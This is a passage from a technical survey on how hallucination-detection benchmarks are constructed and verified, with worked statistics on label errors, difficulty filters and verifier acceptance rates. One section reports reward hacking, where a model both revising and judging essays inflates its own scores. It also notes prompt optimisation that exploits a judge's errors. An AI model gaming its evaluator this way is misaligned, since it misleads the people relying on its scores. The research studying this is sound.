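
These problems all arise because the easiest way to make a false answer plausible is to keep it close to the truth, and an answer that is close enough may no longer be false. Pandit and colleagues generated 50 false answers per question and grouped them by meaning. The groups that misled detectors were slightly closer to the correct answer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.715, compared with 0.696 for the others.

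HaluAgent's instructions can conflict. After automatic revision, the generator's prompt included instructions to mix in partial truths and, in some cases, to add conditions that the source does not directly refute. But the verifier's rules require a false answer to contradict the source or at least be inconsistent with it, so a condition that the source neither supports nor refutes may satisfy the prompt and still break this rule. (The instruction about conditions also refers to examination standards, apparently left over from a trial document about an exam.) Another of the verifier's rules requires a false answer to accord with facts and logic. A non-factual answer can't meet this rule literally, so Zhang and colleagues presumably meant that it should be coherent.

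A human audit of HaluAgent's unfiltered output suggests how often models fail to write a proper false answer. The three students who checked it accepted 92% of the false answers, a smaller share than of the correct ones.

When detectors accept such answers, they may sometimes be right rather than missing a subtle error. In MedHallu, detection was worst on answers with missing information, where a test model was right 54% of the time, and best on fabricated evidence, at 76.6%. Pandit and colleagues conclude that models have trouble with partly accurate claims. But a detector that accepts an incomplete answer such as "Penicillin kills bacteria" has made no factual mistake. It has not clearly broken its instructions either, because the detector prompt describes this type as pointing out what is untrue without giving the correct information, which the penicillin answer doesn't do.

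Li and colleagues similarly report that most of ChatGPT's failures on HaluEval summaries involved the pattern for true but unsupported statements. Their exact counts are doubtful, since they list 3,106 failures on this pattern but only 2,614 summaries that use it.

Items can also be difficult because the detector lacks the source. One MedHallu question is whether the loss of vision from amblyopia (lazy eye) is permanent. The source reports that older people who lose sight in their good eye can recover some vision in the weaker one. The false answer is that the loss is permanent unless treated in childhood, which was long the conventional view. This answer contradicts the source, so the label is defensible, but the three models that voted on it had not seen the source, and without it the false answer was a reasonable choice. Across the hard items, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.625 without the source text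 and 0.811 with it. If half the answers were hallucinated, a detector that flagged every answer would score higher than 0.625.

When the answers are computer code, a program can test whether they work. For *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinated code, Claude Sonnet wrote false versions of about 40,000 real code completions. The builders warn that some of these may be valid code, so a judge that correctly accepts them would lose points. They therefore ran the code in isolated environments and had human experts review it. Most questions about documents can't be tested this way, so a builder has to compare the answer with the source, and ideally with facts outside it, and keep this check separate from any judgement of how convincing the answer is.

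### Why the hardest items contain the most errors

Keeping only the hardest items can greatly increase the share of wrong labels in a benchmark. Suppose 2% of 1,000 items are mislabelled because the "false" answer is really correct. A good detector will usually accept these answers, and the benchmark will count each acceptance as a failure. Suppose this happens on 90% of the mislabelled items, and the detector fails on 10% of the sound ones. If the builder keeps only the items counted as failures, 18 mislabelled items and 98 sound ones remain, so the mislabelled share rises from 2% to about 16%.

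| | Before selection | Kept as "hard" |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled items | 20 | 18 |
| Sound items | 980 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 116 |
| Share mislabelled | 2% | about 16% |

The same calculation works for any filter of this kind:

share mislabelled after selection = π × c / f

Here π is the share of items mislabelled at the start, c is the share of mislabelled items that the filter keeps, and f is the share of all items that it keeps. In the example, the share of kept items that are mislabelled is 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.116, or 15.5%.

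A better detector increases the share of mislabelled items in the "hard" subset. If it fails on only 2% of the sound items, about 20 of them remain with the 18 mislabelled ones, so nearly half of the subset is mislabelled. Requiring several detectors to fail has a similar effect. If three detectors like the one in the table failed independently, about 15 mislabelled items and one sound item would remain. Real detectors share many weaknesses, so more sound items would remain, but a stricter filter would still usually raise the share of errors.

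The formula comes from work on images, where researchers have measured the effect directly. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied ImageNet, a collection of photographs for testing image classifiers. People have since relabelled its 50,000 validation images, so the original errors can be counted. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Among the images that one standard classifier got wrong, 28% were mislabelled, and among those that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong, 61% were. Only 11% of this last group were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are what a difficulty filter is meant to find. The percentages may not carry over to text, but the reasoning does not depend on the kind of data.

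Less direct evidence from text supports the same conclusion. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined filtering language tests by removing the items that are easy for models. Filtering with stronger models left items on which human annotators agreed less, but the results could not show whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions for testing leading models. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version, so some of their apparent failures seem to have come from faults in the exam.

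Human review can limit labeling errors. Guo estimated that about 10% of the labels in ImageNet-A, a published set of difficult images, were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. ImageNet-A's builders had people select clear images after filtering, which may explain the result. But the set also uses only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and Guo found that filters restricted in this way collect fewer errors.

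Pandit and colleagues do not report an error rate for each difficulty level in MedHallu, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Its hard items must mislead three models, and such a filter should concentrate errors. The filter also puts those three models at a disadvantage, because an item counts as hard only if it has already misled them. GPT-4o mini, for example, has an F1 of 0.783 on the easy items and 0.446 on the hard ones. The 2021 work on filtering found that a model usually falls in the rankings when researchers use it as the filter.

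Builders have continued to develop difficulty selection, partly to produce training data for detectors. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) introduces a "fool rate", the share of judge models that accept a piece of hallucinated code as correct. On this scale, MedHallu's hard, medium and easy answers would score 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The builders store the rate with each item, which makes it easy to review the most suspicious items first, but they do not filter on it in their main experiment. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes a repeated contest in which a generator learns to write claims that are hard to detect and a detector learns to catch them. As the detector improves, writing true claims becomes a better way for the generator to get past it, so the contest needs an independent check that the claims are false.

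An audit of the whole benchmark can easily miss labelling errors concentrated in the hard subset. In the worked example, a random sample of 100 items would contain about two mislabelled ones, and the builder could truthfully report that 98% of the labels were right even though 16% of those in the hard subset were wrong. Guo recommends that builders of image benchmarks run their filter on a relabelled collection and report the error rate among the images that remain. For hallucination benchmarks, the simplest equivalent is to have people check a separate sample of the hard items.

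## Collecting false answers that models give unprompted

A benchmark builder can collect false answers that a model gives by mistake, instead of instructing a model to write them. The builder puts a model in a situation where it is likely to err, saves its reply, and has another model check the reply against a trusted document.

The main argument for collecting unprompted mistakes comes from Liang, Song and colleagues (2023), who built the Chinese benchmark *UHGEval*. They object that when a prompt dictates the mistake, as HaluEval's does, nobody can tell whether a model would make it unprompted. Unprompted mistakes are also more useful for research into causes, because researchers can compare the model's internal states at the wrong words and at the right ones. They concede that they have not tested whether prompted and unprompted mistakes differ.

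Most automated collections are only partly natural. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call a benchmark semi-natural if its errors are genuine but its builders chose conditions that produce more of them. Such a benchmark overrepresents the errors those conditions encourage. Both worked on PsiloQA and now class it as semi-natural, although its 2025 paper listed its answers as natural. *HACK* (2025), which induces hallucinations by putting harmless text before a question, similarly warns that errors in ordinary use may have different triggers and properties from those in its own data.

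### Two early pipelines

In *AutoHall*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2023) start with claims on climate, public health and Wikipedia topics, each already labelled true or false in an existing dataset. They tell a model that the claim's authenticity is unknown and ask for one reference about it, with a summary. A model then reads the claim and the reference and decides whether the claim is true. If its verdict differs from the dataset's label, the pipeline marks the reference as hallucinated.

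One of the true claims is that the sun has cooled slightly during the last 35 years of global warming. The model answered with a supposed NASA article reporting that the sun's energy had slightly increased. This contradicted a claim known to be true, which exposed the hallucination. Across three datasets, five models hallucinated references for 16% to 31% of the claims.

The method takes little work because the fact-checking already exists, but the label is indirect. It depends on whether the reference leads to the right verdict, so an invented article that supports a true claim is labelled factual. When Cao and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand, the classifying step was right in 92, and most of its errors were missed hallucinations. They point out that missed hallucinations don't affect the examples labelled hallucinated. They do end up among the examples labelled factual, though, and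 if about 80 of the 100 had that label, up to a tenth of those were really hallucinated.

The request also encourages errors, since asking for a reference suggests that one exists. ChatGPT's references were hallucinated for 39.1% of the false climate claims, which implies only about 11% to 13% for the true ones. Any faults in the fact-checking also carry over to the labels. For example, the dataset records as false a claim that humans have added "just" one part of CO2 in 10,000 to the atmosphere over 250 years, so AutoHall labelled ChatGPT's supporting reference as hallucinated. But the evidence attached to the claim gives a rise from 280 to 415 parts per million, or 1.35 parts in 10,000, so the figure in the reference was roughly right.

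UHGEval gives the model even less direction. Five Chinese models received the opening of a news article from 2015 to 2017 and continued it without instructions. The pipeline kept the three most fluent continuations, then picked the one with the smallest share of its keywords in the rest of the article. GPT-4 checked each keyword against the article and explained why it rejected any, and people rechecked the result.

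| Stage | Continuations left |
|---|---|
| One picked per article | 17,503 |
| GPT-4 finds a hallucination | 8,314 |
| People confirm it | 5,141 |

The annotators rejected 38% of the continuations that GPT-4 had flagged, though some of the rejected ones had other faults, such as repeating the opening. Nine people with journalism degrees did the work in 22 days. They marked as few words as possible. For example, in a sentence calling *Journey to the West* an American novel and one of the Four Great Classics, only "American" would be marked, because changing that word corrects the sentence.

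Checking a continuation for truth is odd because the model can't know what the reporter wrote next. One article opens with the results of a consumer vote on green foods in Jiangsu province. A model's continuation said that Jiangsu was among the most developed provinces in green food production, and GPT-4 flagged this claim because the article contained no evidence for it. The article does lack that evidence, but the claim may well be true. It is unfaithful to text the model had not seen, and nobody has shown that it is factually wrong.

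### PsiloQA step by step

PsiloQA, which Rykov and colleagues built two years later, contains questions with definite answers and needs no human labelling. Its labels apply to the exact words that are wrong, called a span, instead of the whole reply.

1. GPT-4o receives a random Wikipedia passage in one of 14 languages. It writes an easy, a medium and a hard question in that language, with answers. The prompt forbids any reference to the passage.
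2. Other models answer the questions without the passage.
3. GPT-4o receives the passage, the question, its own recorded answer and the model's reply. It copies out the reply and puts tags around anything relevant that contradicts the passage or "introduces new information".
4. Simple rules remove replies that GPT-4o altered while copying or tagged incorrectly. Another model, gpt-oss-120B, removes subjective questions, questions that make no sense on their own, and refusals to answer. Filtering removed 6,575 samples in all.

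In the team's example, Japan Airlines was fully privatised in 1987, according to the passage. A model that was not given the passage answered 1989, and GPT-4o tagged only the year.

The resulting dataset has 63,792 training samples, 3,355 for validation and 2,897 for testing. Labelling them with GPT-4o cost about $535, or less than a cent per reply. With the passage withheld, roughly four in five replies contained a hallucination (only about 14,000 had no tagged span), compared with one in five in the human-labelled part of HaluEval.

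To check the labels, three people marked errors in 100 of the English test replies. Rykov and colleagues measured agreement as intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters both parties marked divided by the number either marked. This measure is strict, so two people who mark "1989" and "in 1989" agree about the error but have an IoU of only 4/7, or 57%. Pairs of annotators averaged 76.8%, and GPT-4o reached 71.0% against the three annotators' combined marks, so it did nearly as well as a person, at least in English. Nobody checked the other 13 languages this way, and the team acknowledges that GPT-4o's ability varies between them.

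The choice of models limits what the errors can represent. All 24 are open models with between 135 million and about nine billion parameters. Some of their mistakes are crude. When asked for the Latin name of a mushroom, one model answered "Amanita rubescens-Team". Larger models probably make subtler mistakes. In ten of the 14 languages, all the replies come from a single model, so a difference between Arabic and Swedish results may be due to the models rather than the languages.

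PsiloQA also can't measure how often models hallucinate rather than admit ignorance, because its last step deletes the answers in which models admit ignorance. GPT-4o also tags information that isn't in the passage, so some tagged words may be true.

Later papers reuse and extend the method. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) takes PsiloQA's questions and collects new errors from SmolLM2, a family of small models. *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) collects long answers, which average 5,682 characters, compared with 381 in PsiloQA's English test set. Seven models answered questions about English Wikipedia articles without seeing the articles. One model then broke each answer into small facts, and another compared each fact with the whole article, not just a passage. This makes it less likely that a true detail counts as new information, but a fact that the article neither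 supports nor contradicts still counts as hallucinated. The automatic labels matched human labels fairly well on which sentences were wrong (F1 of 0.867) but much less well on which words were wrong (0.569).

### From a presumed label to a judged one

When a model is prompted to give a false answer, the answer can be presumed false, but when a model answers a question normally, its answer has to be checked. In an automated pipeline, another prompted model does the checking, and its mistakes become labeling errors in the benchmark.

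Which labels are least reliable depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 replies, wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones and missing 10% of the hallucinated ones.

| | 80% of replies hallucinated | 20% of replies hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hallucinated | 740, of which 20 wrongly (3%) | 260, of which 80 wrongly (31%) |
| Labelled correct | 260, of which 80 wrongly (31%) | 740, of which 20 wrongly (3%) |

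The judge is equally accurate in both columns. When errors are as common as in PsiloQA, the labels marking answers as correct are the less reliable ones. When errors are rare, as with a strong model answering everyday questions, nearly a third of the answers recorded as hallucinations would actually be correct. A detector that makes the same mistakes as the judge would also get an inflated score.

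Replies are harder to judge when they are more complicated. *OptArgus* (2026), which studies errors in mathematical optimization models written by LLMs, found that one natural output could contain several interacting errors. With 6,292 outputs to label, experts labeled each output as a whole and did not label the finer error types.

*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this by planting the errors. Its benchmark marks unsupported spans in code, in answers about developer tool output, and in answers about documents such as research papers and Wikipedia pages. Every new item starts from an answer presumed correct. For code, that answer is the developers' actual fix for a reported bug. For most of the other material, a model writes the answer from the evidence.

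To make a hallucinated item, a model proposes small replacements, listing the original words and the false ones. A program then makes the substitution, so the exact start and end of the false span are known. In one case, the edit put an invented function name, "set_active_device", into an otherwise correct line of code, and the label covers only that name. The program rejects an edit if the original words occur more than once, if the change is too broad, or if the invented name already appears in the evidence. It also rejects edits containing words that reveal the error, such as "incorrect". Only about half of the attempted code edits are kept.

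Kovács and colleagues created 74,285 new examples, half of them with planted errors. The full benchmark also includes PsiloQA and the human-labelled RAGTruth, so not all of its error spans were planted. Some of the presumed labels were wrong. With help from a model, the team reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set, removed 23, and relabelled five as free of hallucination. The other new test labels were checked only automatically.

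Natural errors in code would have been very hard to label this way. When the team asked large general-purpose models to find the planted spans in code, the best reached an F1 of only 0.22. That model caught over half of the false text, but only 13% of what it marked was false. The models mostly flagged correct new code as unsupported, presumably because a repair contains lines that are not in the old program. If such a model were used to collect natural code errors, most of the collection would be correct code.

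Planted errors come from the injector, not from a model answering unprompted, and Kovács and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to estimate how common hallucinations are in practice. There is some evidence that detectors can still learn from planted errors. *HalluPeer* (2026) planted errors in peer reviews of scientific papers and trained a detector on them. The detector found all 20 genuine errors that annotators had identified in 1,161 real reviews, but it also flagged 22.1% of the sound material. If that rate is per review, it raised about 250 false alarms. The genuine errors were also made by reviewers, so they may not resemble a chatbot's.

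### Errors of memory and errors of reading

The models in PsiloQA answer without seeing the passage, so they can use only what they retained from training, and their mistakes are errors of memory. Many products instead retrieve a document, give it to the model and ask for an answer based on it. A model given a document with the year 1987 is unlikely to write 1989, and when it does make a mistake, it has usually misread or mixed up something in the document.

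Errors are harder to detect when the model has seen the passage. On the Zilpo Road question, a model without the passage might name any highway in the region, while a model with it is more likely to wrongly answer Interstate 64, which the passage also mentions. A detector can catch many errors made from memory by checking whether the name or number appears in the passage. Interstate 64 would pass that check, so the detector has to use what the passage says about how the roads connect.

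Models give some false answers from memory because they don't know the correct one, and others even though they do. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) separates the two by asking the model repeatedly to establish whether it knows the answer. The second kind can be common. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a Claude model had to choose between two candidates in questions about scientists. In 61% of its errors, it had correctly answered separate questions about both of the facts needed to choose. Complete ignorance explained at most 5.5% of the errors. PsiloQA does not record which kind each error is, but ignorance probably plays a larger part there because it uses small models and obscure Wikipedia subjects.

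If models make different errors when answering from memory than when answering from a passage, a detector trained on one kind of error should do worse on the other. Rykov and colleagues trained the same small model on PsiloQA's English data and on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where models were given the passages. On Mu-SHROOM, a set of answers to general-knowledge questions, the PsiloQA version reached an IoU of 58.5% and the RAGTruth version 40.3%. This fits the prediction, but two other differences could also explain the gap: PsiloQA had more training data, and its answers came from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's.

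*Enoki* reports the opposite test, in which a Qwen3-8B detector trained on PsiloQA scored 12.5 on RAGTruth, against 42.2 for one trained on RAGTruth itself. The PsiloQA-trained detector also scored lower on PsiloQA, at 8.1 against 23.8, so a mismatch between training and test data cannot be its only problem. The scoring rule may contribute, since it gives no credit for a marked span that extends even slightly beyond the reference span. A difference between the two kinds of error is plausible, but these experiments do not isolate it.

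A cleaner design would vary only whether the model sees the passage. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (2024) comes close, because its questions are about information that was not in the model's training data, and it controls whether the prompt includes that information. Apart from lucky guesses, a correct answer then has to come from the prompt.

Builders can also collect reading errors automatically by giving the model the source passage, though fewer of its replies will then be wrong. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) marks hallucinated spans in recent language models' summaries and answers by comparing them with reference texts. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth with answers from three newer models, in which a judge model marked the unsupported spans. In a sample that the researchers inspected, most of the marked spans were real hallucinations and clear misses were rare. The judge model's main error was flagging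 supported text, especially in question answering and in descriptions of structured data.

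## How verifier modules accept and reject items

Generators sometimes write something true when told to write something false, so most builders who plant false answers also add a verifier, often the same model that wrote the items. The verifier's value depends on how often it accepts faulty items and how often it accepts sound ones.

### HaluAgent's three checks

HaluAgent's verifier uses separate prompts to check the correct answer, the false answer and the error type. Each prompt tells the model to act as an inspector, lists rules, and asks for a verdict with reasons. Zhang and colleagues published the rules in Chinese, and the table paraphrases them.

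| Check | Rules |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | The extract from the document must contain an answer to the question. The recorded answer must be right, agree with the extract, and be factual, logical and reasonable in itself. |
| False answer | The answer must be a wrong reply to the question. It must contradict the extract or fail to fit its information and logic. It must also be factual, logical and reasonable in itself. |
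| Error type | The answer must fit the definition of its assigned type. For an error of time or place, everything except the time or place must be right. |

A false answer therefore has to contradict the extract and still be reasonable. If the question is when Rembrandt was born, 14 June 1605 meets both requirements because it differs from the date in the extract but doesn't look odd. A birth date in 2050 would contradict the extract but wouldn't be reasonable. The unicorns on the plains of Atlantis that Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate fabrication would probably fail for the same reason.

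The rules for error types are the most complicated. A fabrication must contain wholly invented content, while an entity error must involve something real. For example, naming an invented film as the winner at Cannes is a fabrication, but naming the wrong real film is an entity error, so the verifier has to distinguish real films from invented ones. The definition of fabrication can also conflict with the check on false answers, because it covers claims that no existing source can confirm, and the extract might not contradict such a claim.

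HaluAgent rejects items that break a rule and items for which the verifier's verdict is uncertain. Dropping uncertain items should leave fewer errors in the benchmark, but it probably also removes sound items whose answers are hard to confirm. MUCH similarly lost the answers on which its two labelling models disagreed.

### What the checks remove

To evaluate the verifier, Zhang and colleagues sampled 300 correct answers, 300 false answers and 300 type labels from unfiltered output, and the same numbers from verified output. Three students labelled each sample, and the majority vote determined the final label.

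| | Sound before verification | Sound after verification | Faults in 300, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 96.33% | 98.67% | 11 and 4 |
| False answers | 92.00% | 99.00% | 24 and 3 |
| Error types | 76.00% | 94.33% | 72 and 17 |

The gains for false answers and error types are too large to be due to chance, but the gain for correct answers could be, since it comes from a difference of seven faults.

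An item, meaning one question with its correct answer, one false answer and that answer's type, is sound only if all its parts are. The share of verified items that fail at least one check is 5.7% if every item with another fault also has a wrong type, and 8.0% if no item has more than one fault. The 95% confidence interval around 5.7% runs from 3.6% to 8.9%, and the margin on 8.0% is about three points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

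Most of these faults are wrong type labels, which matter least. Without them, the range is 1.3% to 2.3%. But a multiple-choice question in C-FAITH has three false answers, any of which could be faulty. If faults are independent, about 4% of such questions would have a wrong recorded answer or a "false" answer that breaks the rules.

A short formula separates the verifier's contribution from the generator's. Suppose the verifier accepts a share a of the faulty items and a share b of the sound ones. Then

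odds of a fault after filtering = odds of a fault before filtering × (a / b)

where the odds are the number of faulty items divided by the number of sound ones. A ratio a/b of 1 means that the verifier changes nothing, and a ratio of 0 means that it catches every fault. For HaluAgent's false answers, the odds fell from 24/276 to 3/297, which gives a ratio of about 0.12. The verifier accepted faulty answers at roughly an eighth of the rate at which it accepted sound ones.

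| Check | Ratio a/b | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | about 0.35 | 0.11 to 1.13 |
| False answers | about 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.39 |
| Error types | about 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.33 |

The interval for correct answers includes 1, so the audit can't rule out that this check achieved nothing.

These ratios hold only if both samples came from the same generation run. Zhang and colleagues describe improving the generator's prompts after the human evaluation, which suggests that both samples came from the original prompts, but they don't say so explicitly. If the verified sample came from the improved prompts, the ratios overstate the verifier's effect because they include some of the generator's improvement.

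Accuracy is a poor substitute for the ratio. A verifier that accepted everything would be 96.33% accurate on HaluAgent's unfiltered correct answers but would remove no faults. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same two acceptance rates to work out when verifiers save human labelling, and also finds that high accuracy does not guarantee a useful verifier.

The ratio leaves out the sound items that a verifier rejects. Combining the human audit with the three pass rates under the original prompts (97.5%, 88% and 71%) gives a rough estimate of how many there are. The verifier would have accepted nearly all the sound correct answers, about 95% of the sound false answers and 88% of the sound type labels. Around two-fifths of the false answers it rejected, and a third of the type labels it rejected, would have been sound. Those shares are smaller than for the flagging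 model that Harris and colleagues tested on health questions, where about three-quarters of the flagged questions were sound.

The audit is also limited because the students worked from the verifier's own rules. It measures how well the model applies those rules, so it could miss flaws in the rules themselves. For example, if a rule lets through a "false" answer that is half true, the students may accept it too.

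### Optimising prompts against the verifier

With the original prompts, only 62.50% of HaluAgent's items passed all three checks. To waste less computation, Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite the generator's prompts before the main run:

1. The generator writes items from a small set of training documents, and the verifier explains what is wrong with those it rejects.
2. An optimiser, which is another prompted model, uses these explanations to write several new versions of the prompt.
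3. The version whose output passes most often goes into the next round.
4. The process stops when the pass rate on 20 validation documents falls, or after five rounds.

The pass rate rose from 62.50% to 81.16% after one round and 88.41% after two, then fell to 86.15% after the third, so the team kept the prompts from the second. The last two percentages are consistent with 61 of 69 items and 56 of 65, a difference well within chance, so the choice between those prompts hardly matters. The overall rise from 62.50% to 88.41% is much too large for chance, and it means that 1,000 accepted items require about 1,130 drafts instead of 1,600.

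This saving is real, but a higher pass rate doesn't show that the items got better. The generator may be writing fewer faulty items, or it may be writing faulty items that the verifier is less likely to catch. In the invented figures below, each change raises the pass rate from 80% to 87.5%.

| | Original prompt | Fewer faults | Faults harder to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound items written | 800 | 900 | 800 |
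| Faulty items written | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Sound items accepted | 760 | 855 | 760 |
| Faulty items accepted | 40 | 20 | 115 |
| Pass rate | 80% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Faulty share of accepted items | 5% | 2.3% | 13.1% |

A builder can't distinguish the last two columns from the pass rate alone. Someone has to label a sample from the new prompts, but HaluAgent's human evaluation seems to have taken place before the optimisation.

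The risk is greater when one model does every job, as Qwen-2-72B-Instruct does in HaluAgent. The optimiser revises the prompts based on what this particular model rejects, and the generator then avoids it. Some revisions seem to be honest clarifications, such as adding an example to the definition of a time or place error and explicitly requiring that the time or place be wrong. Others are meant to make false answers more persuasive. The revised prompt for these answers asks for wording that would convince a reader who doesn't know the subject, and suggests citing invented data, studies or authorities where possible. An answer written this way is more likely to pass the verifier's check for reasonableness.

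Experiments on other tasks show that scores can be inflated when the same model revises text and judges it. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 both edit and judge college application essays over five rounds. The judge's scores rose well above those of human graders, who thought the essays had got worse by the last round. The two agreed strongly only on grammar and punctuation. When GPT-4 filled both roles, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human scores rose too.

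Pan and colleagues also found that the gap became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge were given different amounts of the earlier drafts and feedback. When a copy of the judge was given each essay alone, its scores stayed close to the human scores. HaluAgent's verifier also judges items through a separate prompt, so it may be less prone to this gap than the essay judges were. But the optimiser still receives the verifier's objections, and the pipeline still selects prompts based on the verifier's verdicts.

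In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), by contrast, the method stayed ahead of a rival under every outside judge. The paper had used a Llama model both to guide its search for better prompts and to score the results, which raised the concern that the gain was circular. To check, it had judges from other model families rescore the same outputs from ten of its own prompts and ten of the rival's. HaluAgent could have used an outside judge as an easy test too, although this would miss any error the judges share.

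A verifier's strictness can also affect how well prompts tuned against it generalise. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), prompts tuned to a strict judge were narrow and overfitted to particular cases, and prompts tuned to a lenient judge transferred better to the strict one than the reverse. HaluAgent's verifier is strict in that it drops uncertain items, and the stray mention of examination standards in its revised prompt looks like the same kind of overfitting. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, concludes from months of running such prompt-tuning loops commercially that optimisation exploits a judge's errors instead of averaging them out.

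### Self-checks, panels and people

*MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025) also uses one model to check its own output. It converts existing datasets into 828,974 medical statements labelled factual or not. Llama-3.3-70B combines an examination question with its right answer to make a true statement, or with a wrong option to make a false one. It also alters sentences in research summaries. For patient records, the pipeline takes a detail such as age from another patient's record. The same Llama model then judges each statement, and the pipeline keeps those where the verdict matches the label. For statements from examination questions and summaries, the pipeline also gives the model the recorded answer or the original sentence to judge against.

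The model sometimes corrected the falsehood it was supposed to state. One draft was meant to claim that threonine is involved in making a fat called ceramide, but it first explained that the substance is really serine and then gave the false version "according to the given answer". Lamarche and colleagues remove such drafts with a word filter, which rejects any statement made from an examination question if it contains "question", "answer", "statement", "however", "above" or "shown". The filter is crude, because a good medical sentence can easily include "however" or "shown", but they have enough statements to accept the loss.

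Together, the two filters kept 82% of the statements from patient records, 91% and 93% of those from two examination sets, and 99% of the summaries. Two doctoral students, both co-authors, then reviewed 100 statements of each kind. On average, they judged 84% of the examination statements, 92% of those from patient records and all of the summaries to be valid. One student accepted 96.3% of the whole sample and the other 86.3%.

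The examination statements did worst even though the verifier had the recorded answers. The filters had removed about 9% of them, and about 16% of the rest were invalid. Even if every removal was justified, the filters caught no more than about two-fifths of the invalid statements. The check probably missed the others because it compared each statement with the recorded answer, and a statement can match that answer without being specific enough to be valid. According to Lamarche and colleagues, most of the disputed statements were not specific enough, for example because they were true in a narrow context but false as general claims.

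HaluCheck uses three models from different developers both to write the edits and to check them. Simple programs first check the format, for example that each altered passage has its true counterpart. All three models, including the one that wrote the item, then score it for validity, fluency, coherence, naturalness and other qualities. Qiu and colleagues keep the item only if all three scores exceed a threshold. In a later manual inspection, the team judged 95% to 100% of sampled items valid as wholes, depending on the subset, although the edits in records of AI agents scored lower. The inspectors knew which changes the models had made, so they were confirming known labels, which the team notes is easier than finding errors unaided.

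PerHalluEval relies on people for the final decision. Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *PerHalluEval*, took 4,000 questions and 4,000 news articles from existing Persian datasets and had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each write a false answer or summary. GPT-4o then says yes or no to each candidate, and the pipeline calculates

score = P(yes) − P(no)

from the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. The highest score wins. Like HaluEval's selection step, this rewards plausibility and would favour a candidate that happened to be true.

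Three annotators therefore labelled every selected text, and the team kept those that at least two considered hallucinated. The team kept 3,829 answers and 3,917 summaries, rejecting 4.3% and 2.1% respectively. Without this step, the benchmark would have included 171 questions with a "false" answer that most annotators did not consider false.

*KnowHal* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about images, has a stricter standard for accepting items. Models helped write its 14,400 question-and-answer pairs, half of which have a misleading premise. Three annotators check whether each answer is correct, clear and unique, and whether each misleading question works. They can revise or replace a pair, but all three must approve the result. In an audit of 800 pairs, annotators accepted 725 (90.6%) without changes. At that rate, about 1,350 pairs in the full benchmark would have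 needed revision. When the three judged 50 samples independently, their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.854.

A unanimous vote rejects more faulty items than a majority vote, but it also rejects more sound ones. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each accepts 95% of sound items and 20% of faulty ones. A majority rule accepts 99% of the sound items and 10% of the faulty ones. A unanimous rule accepts fewer than 1% of the faulty items but loses 14% of the sound ones. KnowHal's annotators can repair a rejected pair, which avoids most of that loss, whereas HaluCheck discards any item that one of its models scores too low.

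### Errors that generators and verifiers share

The calculation for three reviewers assumes that they make different mistakes. But a verifier may tend to make the same mistakes as the generator, in which case it is most likely to fail on the items the generator got wrong. For example, a model that misreads a passage and records a wrong answer may misread the passage again when it checks that answer.

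HaluAgent's results fit this idea. Its verifier did worst on correct answers, where each fault is a mistake the generator made in an answer meant to be correct. It did better on false answers, where a fault usually means the generator failed to follow an instruction. But the verified samples contained only four faults of one kind and three of the other, so the difference could be due to chance.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of unrelated models, using nine sets of problems from arithmetic to general knowledge. It measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and potentially largest when they checked those of another family.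 Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but not from unrelated models.

HaluAgent's self-checking brought gains of 2.3 percentage points for correct answers, 7 for false answers and 18.3 for type labels, so a model can benefit from checking its own output. This is compatible with the findings of Lu and colleagues, where self-checking helped older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 more than newer reasoning models. HaluAgent and MedHal both use models of the older kind. The researchers suspect that newer models have little left to gain because they already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in only 1% to 2% of those by the two older families. Lu and colleagues' verifiers also had to work out the right answer, while HaluAgent's can look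 it up in the extract.

Using a verifier from a different developer than the generator's may reduce the mistakes the two models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are especially likely to make the same mistakes when they share a developer or underlying architecture. It also found that more accurate models have more mistakes in common, so changing the developer may help less as models improve.

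Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the benefit can be small. They studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

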